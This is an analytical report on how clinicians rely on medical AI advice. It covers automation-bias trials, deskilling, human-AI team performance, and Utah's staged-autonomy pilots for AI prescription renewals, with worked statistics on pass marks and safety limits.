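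*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors in three of six cases. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with errors.

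The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show that wrong advice is worse than no advice. It also had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong recommendations lowered accuracy well below baseline, while correct ones made an accurate decision much more likely.

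Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

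| Radiologists' experience | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. A hospital that has its most senior staff review outputs will therefore catch more errors but still miss many.

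Clinicians can also rely too much on software when it flags nothing. The same review describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. This matters for any system that clears patients, because the reader has nothing in particular to check when the system marks nothing.

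These experiments contained far more errors than a system in clinical use would produce, and nobody's health depended on the answers. Clinicians might be more careful with real patients, but they might also be less alert after seeing 200 correct outputs in a row. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of actual care in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, that software had made from heart tracings. In 10% of cases, patients then received unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

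Wrong advice may mislead physicians whether it comes from an AI or a person. *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes an experiment in which researchers attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount. Consulting a colleague instead of the AI would not remove the risk, though a colleague advises on far fewer patients.

### Explanations and visible reasoning

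One way to help clinicians decide whether to rely on a model's output is to show them how it reached its answer. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, using OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that can search the medical literature, examine parts of an image and use clinical calculators while it works. Three US physicians compared its answers on 315 cases, mostly from exams and textbooks, with answers from o3 without tools and from the older GPT-4o. The physicians did not know which model produced each answer.

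In one case, a 24-year-old woman had a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the standard drug. When it had tools, it searched the guidelines, found that adenosine can dangerously narrow the airways of people with asthma, and recommended verapamil instead, which was the reference answer. A physician could quickly confirm this in the guideline.

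The physicians preferred the tool-using model's reasoning in 265 of the 315 cases (84%), most often because it cited literature or guidelines. But its answer was right in only 110 cases (35%), so they must have preferred its reasoning in at least 155 of the 205 cases it got wrong. Their preference was therefore a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

Yan and colleagues counted a physician as relying on an answer if he or she ranked it first of the three.

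| The tool-using model's answer | Ranked first | Ranked second or third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 105 | 5 | 110 |
| Wrong | 49 | 156 | 205 |

The physicians relied on 23.9% of the wrong answers, and 49 of the 154 answers they ranked first (32%) were wrong. This measure doesn't closely reflect patient care, because the physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong. In practice, they could have rejected all three, or missed an error when they saw only one answer.

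The same ranking complicates the comparison with the model without tools. Physicians relied on 27.4% of that model's wrong answers and ranked 52.9% of its right answers below first place. The second figure may overstate their distrust, because only one version could come first when both were right. Yan and colleagues conclude that tools and visible steps improve trust but do not remove over-reliance. A current version of the model would probably be more accurate, which would leave physicians fewer errors to catch but would not show that they had become better at catching them.

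*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a more direct test of explanations. Physicians answered, saw a language model's response and answered again, then saw its reasoning and answered a third time. When the response was biased, physicians' second answers frequently stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The confidence intervals run from about 6 or 7 to several thousand, so the estimates are too imprecise to show how large the effect is.

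Explanations can also fail because many are approximations that a separate method computes after the model has made its prediction. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. Such an explanation may be persuasive even though it misdescribes how the model made its prediction. Explanations are more useful if they direct the clinician to something outside the model, as the asthma guideline did.

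### Rejecting good advice

Clinicians also reject good advice. The officers in the Kenyan trial often ignored sound suggestions or followed them only in part. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, aversion to algorithms appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among people with high expertise.

If so, experience has opposite effects on the two kinds of error. The most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions, but experts may also dismiss more of the right ones. Gupta similarly writes in the Hindustan Times that experienced clinicians may dismiss AI and younger ones may accept it uncritically. A hospital that measures only how many AI errors its reviewers catch would favour the experts without counting the correct suggestions they reject.

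The 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues may be an example of under-reliance. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations. The trial was also small, and after adjustment, the effect of access to the model on physicians' scores could have been anything from a 4-point drop to an 8-point gain.

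Later trials have been somewhat more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites one in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks. It also cites work suggesting that language models help more when physicians have AI training or the software is part of a workflow designed for collaboration.

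### Whether a team beats the better of the two

Under-reliance and over-reliance together explain how a clinician using AI can do worse than the AI alone, which is a serious problem for rules that require a clinician to approve every output. In the analysis of 52 healthcare studies mentioned earlier, AI generally helped clinicians, but fewer than half of the clinician-AI teams did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

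Research outside medicine has found the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from generative AI experiments in 420 papers. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the team would score about 5 points above people alone and 3.5 points below the better of the two.

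Their earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and found a smaller shortfall of −0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains that this average combined two opposite results. The team outperformed both the people and the AI when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). As AI improves, it will be better than people at more tasks, and mandatory review will do more harm.

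The newer result has weaknesses. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. Medical research has a similar gap. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 of them also reported how the AI did alone. The other 31 can't show whether clinicians using AI did better than the AI by itself.

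Defenders of review can reply that the comparison is unfair because researchers pick the better performer after scoring both the clinician and the AI, whereas a hospital has to choose beforehand. Choosing afterwards also rewards luck. If a clinician and an AI are equally good, whichever scores higher in a small experiment will look better than it is. This probably explains part of the shortfall. But this reply weakens as a hospital's evidence improves, because a hospital that has tested both on its own patients knows which is better.

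*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) offers a second reply. It re-analysed all 74 papers in the earlier review and argues that the review reached its pessimistic conclusion because the experiments paid too little attention to human learning. This is plausible, since people need to find out when a system was wrong to learn when to distrust it. However, the argument supports human review only in hospitals that tell reviewers how patients fared, and many do not routinely do so.

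The third reply is that clinicians and AI make different errors, so combining their separate opinions can be more accurate than relying on either alone. ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses* describes a supporting study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which covered more than 2,100 written cases and five language models. The researchers used a computer to combine the diagnoses. Groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians, but people often knew the answer when the AI failed, according to analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Adding one model to a group of people, or one person to a group of models, improved accuracy substantially.

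Suppose an AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and a physician working separately is wrong in 200. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 20 cases, only the physician is wrong in 180, and only the AI is wrong in 80. A second physician then settles the 260 cases in which only one of them is right. Always siding with the AI would be correct in 180 of these, or 69%, so the second physician has to be right more often than that to improve on the AI alone.

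| How often the second physician chooses correctly | Errors in disagreements | Errors both made | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 104 | 20 | 124 |
| 69%, the same as always siding with the AI | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 80% | 52 | 20 | 72 |

The method helps less if the AI and the first physician misdiagnose the same patients. If they shared 80 errors, even a perfect second physician could reduce the total only from 100 to 80. The method also takes a lot of physician time, because a physician has to diagnose every patient before seeing the AI's answer. A reviewer who reads that answer first does not give an independent opinion, so the study does not support the ordinary practice of having a clinician read and approve AI outputs.

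*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* also reports that, in the 52 studies, teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams also did better when people and AI took different parts of a task. That finding was exploratory, but it fits the proposal by Jia and colleagues to delegate only some cases to AI.

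None of the replies justifies reviewing every output by default. As the earlier example with unequal harms showed, review can be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are much more serious than those it adds, but a hospital has to show that its reviewers meet this condition. Where the AI performs better than the reviewers on local patients and they cannot spot its serious errors, mandatory review costs money and may injure patients.

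### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

Even good reviewers may get worse if they rely on AI every day. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. In one randomised trial with 685 patients, this raised the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another with 1,058 patients, the rate rose from 20.3% to 29.1%.

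Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, studied how doctors perform without AI once they have started using it. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland did without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

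The study did not randomise doctors or patients, so the AI may not have caused the fall. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed at the centres. Three months is too short to show whether the effect lasts, and the study covered only one procedure in one country. The review found no other direct evidence of lost skill, so the result justifies monitoring doctors but does not prove that AI makes them worse.

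Even if the effect is real, hospitals should not necessarily stop using the AI. Suppose the detection rate rises by 14.4 percentage points when the AI is on and falls by 6 points when it is off. Patients as a whole then benefit if doctors use the AI in more than about 29% of colonoscopies, or about 41% with the smaller gain of 8.8 points from the second trial. This calculation is rough because the starting rates differed, and extra adenomas found are not the same as cancers prevented.

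The loss of skill matters more for clinicians who supervise an autonomous system, because noticing what the software missed and taking over when it fails both require unassisted skill. A hospital could check for this loss by having doctors do some work without AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 unassisted colonoscopies in each period, which is feasible for a department but hardly for a single doctor.

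### Six conditions for reliance

To accept a model's right outputs and reject its wrong ones, a clinician needs information that helps tell them apart. This information can come from the hospital's tests, the system, the patient or the record. The clinician also needs enough time and authority to act on it, and has to learn from the results.

The hospital should first tell clinicians how accurate the system is for the kind of patient in front of them. As the insulin-dosing example showed, a high overall score can hide poor results for older patients. A doctor who knows only that score will probably check younger patients too closely and older ones not closely enough. The evidence for this condition is mostly indirect. A study of radiologists reported in Axis Imaging News' *How AI Tools Impact Radiologists Differently* found that accurate tools improved their performance and inaccurate ones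 reduced it, which suggests that the radiologists could not fully correct for a poor tool. The mammography experiment offers similar support, since its ten correct suggestions were meant to make the product credible but did not show how accurate it would be on the cases that followed.

Clinicians also need a signal that shows which outputs are more likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested one in a randomised trial of 72 physicians who had trained in AI. Each physician diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a traffic light for each case, based on the average judgement of three other language models.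 Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of the other half.

This is the best evidence for any of the six conditions, but the trial can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the accuracy figure. Other models may also be better at detecting planted errors than natural ones, especially if all the models tend to make the same mistakes. A hospital should therefore test the signal on real outputs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the signal marks 100 as uncertain. If those 100 include 35 of the wrong outputs, clinicians could catch most of the errors by checking them closely. If they include only 5, the signal is no better than chance, and the green light on the other 900 gives false reassurance.

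The third condition is that the clinician has information they can check without relying on the model. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that AI helps in mammography and colonoscopy because it points to a place the doctor can inspect, whereas checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation fits the trials, though none has tested it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. For prescription renewals, the reviewer should therefore see the dated kidney test result, not only a sentence stating that kidney function is adequate.

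Clinicians need enough time to check the model's output. If software handles 200 renewals a day and a proper check takes five minutes, checking them all takes nearly 17 hours of pharmacist time. One pharmacist with seven hours available would have about two minutes per renewal and would have to skip some of the checking. No experiment described here varied the time available, so the support for this condition comes from this arithmetic and from general research showing that vigilance declines with fatigue and heavy caseloads. Time alone is not enough, because the physicians in the 2025 trial had more than 12 minutes per case and still followed wrong advice.

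A clinician who finds an error must also be free to overrule the system. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, studied National Health Service clinicians in simulated diabetes and obstetrics consultations, using prototypes that appeared to be AI. Both the clinicians and the actors who played patients worried about what would happen when the clinician and the AI disagreed, and all expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened. Lawton and colleagues conclude that hospitals should preserve clinicians' autonomy. They did not measure whether these worries change how often clinicians overrule the system. The worries could push clinicians to accept its output, because agreeing is easier to defend if a manager compares each decision with the software's.

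Finally, clinicians need to find out what happened to their patients, and the argument about human learning supports this. However, the feedback they get is often incomplete. If a doctor refuses a renewal that the software recommended, nobody learns whether the drug would have harmed the patient. A hospital can partly make up for this by asking a second clinician to review a sample of disagreements, without knowing which recommendations came from the software, and then sending the doctor the results.

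The absence of a condition is often visible in ordinary records or a short interview.

| Condition | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| Known accuracy for this kind of patient | Clinicians' guesses about accuracy in each group differ widely from the hospital's test results |
| Usable signal of uncertainty | Outputs marked as confident are wrong about as often as the others |
| Independent information | Reviewers approve outputs without opening the image, test result or source |
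| Time | Typical approvals take less time than reading the relevant record |
| Authority to overrule | Junior staff almost never overrule, or rejecting an output requires a form that accepting it does not |
| Feedback | Reviewers can't say what happened to the last ten patients whose outputs they rejected |

These signs are indirect, so a hospital should also test its reviewers. It could give them 300 stored cases, 30 with outputs known to be wrong, and count how many wrong outputs they accept and how many correct ones they reject. If clinicians give their own answer before seeing the output, the hospital can also tell whether the output changed their minds. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies that had clinicians answer first for that reason.

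A reviewer who catches 24 of the 30 errors has a catch rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 92%, so the hospital would need to combine the results of several reviewers for a more precise estimate. Reviewers may also be more careful than usual because they know they are being tested. If they still catch few errors, the hospital should hold the system to the standard of evidence for A3, since most of its wrong outputs would reach patients despite the review.

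## Handing over authority in stages

Testing the reviewers matters most when a hospital plans to withdraw them. Staged autonomy withdraws them in three stages. At first, a clinician reviews each of the system's decisions before it takes effect. Next, decisions take effect at once and a clinician reviews every one afterwards. Finally, clinicians review only a sample. To move to the next stage, the system has to reach a pass mark, usually a minimum agreement rate (the share of its decisions that a reviewing clinician endorses).

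The risk to patients changes at each stage. In the first, a wrong decision reaches the patient only if the reviewer misses it. In the second, every wrong decision reaches the patient, and review can only shorten its effect. A physician who reads Monday's renewals on Tuesday can cancel an unsuitable cholesterol drug before it does much harm, but by then a patient with internal bleeding may already have received a blood thinner. In the third, reviewers read only a sample, so they never see most of the wrong decisions. Suppose a system issues 2,000 renewals a month and 2 are dangerous. A random 5% sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has a 19% chance.

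Moving from the first stage to the second raises a system from A2 to A3 on the autonomy scale, so this step needs the strongest evidence. Utah publishes its agreements with the companies, so its pilots show how a regulator has handled this step.

### Doctronic's prescription renewals

Doctronic makes the renewal software described at the start. In October 2025, the company and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed an agreement still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. It gives Doctronic 12 months of relief from state rules that reserve prescribing to licensed people. The service opened in January 2026.

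A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The software then checks Surescripts, a national network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a physician. Otherwise it asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

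The agreement excludes controlled substances, drugs the law restricts because people may misuse them. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list of permitted drugs also leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is looser than it sounds, because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, even though the memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant to renewing it. Dispensing records don't reliably contain these test results, so the software may have to rely on the patient's memory.

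Under the agreement's three phases, physicians review the renewals of the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal afterwards. From then on they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, analyse escalated cases every quarter and examine overall performance and outcomes once a year. (Press accounts differ on the second phase, which one describes as a 10% sample.)

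Doctronic has to report how often physicians agree with the software, and in later phases how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. But the agreement sets no required levels for these rates. A company could complete 250 reviews in which physicians often disagreed with the software and still argue that it had met the terms, although the state would have to approve the move to the next phase.

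The state has since tightened the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. This is an improvement because the original list had 192 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would have averaged little more than one for each. If 4% of renewals were for drugs that prevent blood clots, those drugs could have moved to the second phase after about 10 cases. The list sorts its drugs into nine classes, and if the groups follow those classes, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group advances. Rarely used drugs may stay under full review for years, which is reasonable because there will be little evidence of how well the software handles them.

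### Pass marks in three pilots

Utah's agreement with Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric prescriptions, sets minimum rates of agreement between physicians and the software. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's summary, the rate must exceed 98% for the first 250 requests, which physicians review before anything goes to the pharmacy, and 99% for the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. The software can renew maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants, but not antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or controlled substances. It also has hard stops that always send the patient to a clinician, including suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects and pregnancy.

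Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because the software diagnoses acne and issues first-time prescriptions. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the pilot began on 5 October 2026 and covers eight creams and gels. Patients scan their faces with a phone app and enter their medical history. The software excludes anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. To pass, it must reach at least 95% agreement and miss no hard stops.

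| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Diagnose mild to moderate acne and prescribe a cream or gel |
| Review before issue | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | 400 patients, weekly |
| Later sample | 5% to 10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |
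| Agreement needed | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |
| Latest stage known | First | Not in the state's summary | First |

The pilot with the most authority has the lowest pass mark. A lower mark is defensible where errors do less harm, provided that the hard stops catch the exceptions. A wrong acne cream usually causes redness, dryness or peeling, while a wrong antidepressant renewal could leave a suicidal patient without a doctor's attention.

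Doctronic told reporters in July that it expected to move soon to fully automated renewals, but in October a physician still had to approve each one, according to Origo's Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Doctronic's 12 months were due to end that month, and under the state's guidance, any extension requires a new decision. Utah has also approved August AI to refill existing prescriptions for stable adults. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the same progression from review beforehand to review afterwards.

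### Doctronic's first five months

In May, the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 69% of those escalations appropriate and the rest overcautious.

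| Software's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 |
| Escalate | 280 | 193 | 87 |

Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals. When escalations are included, they agreed with 848 of 1,000 decisions, or 85%. Each disputed renewal went to a second physician, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

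The 97% rate is the least demanding of these measures. The second physicians reviewed only renewals that the first had questioned, so their opinions could raise the rate but not lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the approved renewals and questioned 6% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86% of all renewals. None of the three rates would meet Legion's 98% pass mark, and only the 97% would meet Nolla's 95%. An agreement that sets a pass mark therefore also needs to specify which decisions count and how many physicians must approve them.

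Doctronic had earlier reported much closer agreement in a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, released in July 2025, where its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. At that rate, physicians in Utah would have questioned about 6 of the 720 renewals instead of 65. The two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't mean that the software got worse.

The 2025 study compared two treatment plans for the same new complaint. In the pilot, a physician judges whether the software has enough information to continue a drug that the patient may have taken for years. The patient's account may be enough to treat a sore throat, but the decision to continue a blood-pressure drug can depend on last month's kidney test. According to the state's memorandum, such records matter most in chronic disease. The study also seems to have used a lenient measure of whether treatment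 plans matched. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases, so in most of the other 19% the plans matched despite different diagnoses. That can be harmless if both plans recommend rest and a painkiller, but it is little evidence of whether the software would notice a reason to stop a drug.

The 99.2% figure nevertheless helped Doctronic win the pilot. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the study convinced the company's founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely and also impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. Those founders were two of the study's authors. A silent trial on renewal requests would have given the state better evidence, because it would have tested the software on the same task it performs in the pilot.

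### What 250 cases can show

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. That is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on the number of cases. If the true rate of serious harm is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean record:

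(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2% after 250 cases without any. After 1,250 such cases, the total for Doctronic's first two phases as first agreed, it could be as high as about 0.24%. If the service later handled 50,000 renewals a year, those rates would mean 600 and 120 serious harms each year.

Even these limits are optimistic. Physicians checked the first 250 renewals before any patient received the drug, so a clean record there reflects both the software and the physicians. Only the next 1,000 renewals go out without that check, and a clean record over those alone would set the limit at 0.3%. The calculation also assumes that every harm is reported. The agreement requires Doctronic to report adverse outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who goes to hospital with a bleed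 may not tell the company. If only half of serious harms were reported, a clean record over all 1,250 renewals would be compatible with a rate of about 0.48%.

Agreement rates are uncertain too. Legion requires agreement on more than 98% of 250, so the lowest passing score is 246, or 98.4%. The 95% confidence interval for that score is about 96.0% to 99.6%. So a system that physicians would agree with only 96% of the time could pass by luck, though it rarely would. The table shows the chance of passing each of Legion's two marks for systems with different long-run agreement rates.

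| Long-run agreement rate | Chance of passing on 250 requests | Chance of passing on 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 98% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

The test on 1,000 requests is much better at separating good systems from mediocre ones, but it takes place after the software has started sending prescriptions directly to pharmacies. A system with a 98% agreement rate would have a 44% chance of reaching that stage, where it would issue about 20 renewals that a physician would have questioned. Legion could avoid this by having physicians review all 1,250 requests beforehand, though any benefit from automation would then come later. As a compromise, it could raise the first stage to 500 requests for the drugs that could do the most harm.

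Nolla's first stage is smaller. If physicians agreed with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the interval would run from about 89% to 98%. The value of the rule about hard stops depends on how many patients have one. If 10 of the 100 patients were pregnant or had another reason for exclusion and the software caught them all, it could still miss as many as 26% of such patients in future. (The rule of three gives 30%, a slight overestimate with so few cases.) The state's guidance mentions "hundreds of cases" before a pilot like this one advances, which would help. Nolla could also test the hard stops on several hundred invented patients, each with a reason for exclusion.

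### Agreement and correctness

Physicians can agree with software at a high rate even when many of its decisions are wrong. In the Doctronic pilot, physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the software had gathered. Suppose a patient forgets to mention that a hospital stopped one of her drugs last week. The dispensing records still list the prescription, so the software recommends renewal and the physician agrees. This agreement counts in the software's favour, although both are wrong. The memorandum acknowledges that a patient's full medical record might reveal such a change, and recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to connect their records or have a free telehealth appointment, but it rejects making either a condition of renewal.

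High agreement is also easy to achieve when most requests are routine. If 99 of every 100 requests should go through, a program that approved every request without reading it would agree with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time and have an 89% chance of passing Legion's first mark. A regulator can detect this by measuring agreement separately on the requests that reviewers would refuse, where such a program would score zero.

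Whether a system passes can depend on who reviews its recommendations. Suppose software recommends 1,000 renewals and 40 of them are wrong. A careful physician and a hurried one might review them as follows.

| | Careful physician | Hurried physician |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong renewals questioned, of 40 | 36 | 8 |
| Right renewals questioned, of 960 | 10 | 4 |
| Agreement rate | 95.4% | 98.8% |

The same software misses a 98% pass mark when the careful physician reviews it and meets the mark when the hurried one does. The experiments on wrong advice showed that even trained physicians often accept a machine's errors, so the second column is plausible. A pass mark based on agreement also gives the company a reason to prefer reviewers who rarely object, whether or not anyone acts on it.

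Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews behind the five-month figures. The state has since started an independent evaluation, and its presentation to the medical licensing board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reported that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other. If so, the software may be about as reliable as a typical reviewer. But the comparison also suggests that physicians disagree about roughly one renewal in ten. Reviewers who disagree that often would hardly ever agree with any system 98% of the time. Legion's narrower list of drugs and firmer rules may make its cases easier to agree on. If they don't, a score above 98% would be a reason to check whether the reviewers were reading the cases.

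Nolla's arrangement is stronger in this respect. The state's guidance requires two independent physicians to approve each prescription in the first stage, and a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews. The state could improve all the pilots by having outside physicians decide a random sample of requests before they see the software's recommendation, then following those patients to learn which decisions were right.

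An agreement rate also counts every disagreement equally. A physician who wants a routine cholesterol test before a renewal and one who notices a dangerous drug combination each add one disagreement. Utah partly corrects for this by having Doctronic rate the risk in each disputed case. In the early reports, the ratings ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. These ratings are more useful than the agreement rate for deciding whether to move to the next stage, but they came from the company and cover only the errors its reviewers noticed.

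### The call for suspension

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. Its members said they had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and interactions, and decide whether the dose is still right. Without this review, a patient could stay on an outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

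The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They concluded that the pilot already met the standard of care and offered to review its data with the board.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but it is less effective against the board's main objection, which concerns what happens when physicians stop approving each case. The *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, warns that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". The board's argument also has a weakness. It describes what a refill review should involve, whereas the state's memorandum says that covering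 clinicians in ordinary practice often approve queues of requests with little individual review. A fair test would compare the software with that practice, but the published results don't include such a comparison.

The dispute changed the pilots. The state removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, flecainide (for abnormal heart rhythms) and butalbital (for headaches), and set up a working group with the board. In May, the state proposed extra checks for riskier drugs that stayed on the list. Before renewing a blood thinner such as apixaban, for example, the software would ask about bleeding, recent surgery and new painkillers, and a yes to any of these would send the case to a physician. The patient would also see a physician at about day 90 and twice a year after that. Nolla met the board before its own pilot began.

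Physicians' organisations remain wary. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board in June to press for strong safeguards. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, told the *Los Angeles Times* that AI tools can help but shouldn't practise medicine alone. If they do, he said, they should meet very high standards, as humans must, but he added, "I don't think they can meet that burden." His prediction is in tension with the association's own October guidance, which lists conditions under which a system could gain authority. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts likewise want requirements comparable to the years of testing and training that doctors undergo, but don't oppose AI prescribing.

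### Liability and widening scope

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who now sits on Utah's healthcare AI advisory group, also raised the concern in *JAMA Health Forum* that the contract was unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient, TechTarget reported. The state later found that the company's terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed removing the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Its guidance now bars companies in the pilots from broadly disclaiming liability and requires them to insure against liability claims or cover the cost themselves.

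Some uncertainty remains about who is responsible for a prescription. Each one carries a licensed physician's name, but the name no longer means that a physician judged the case. Under the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the software issued, though an injured patient can still sue.

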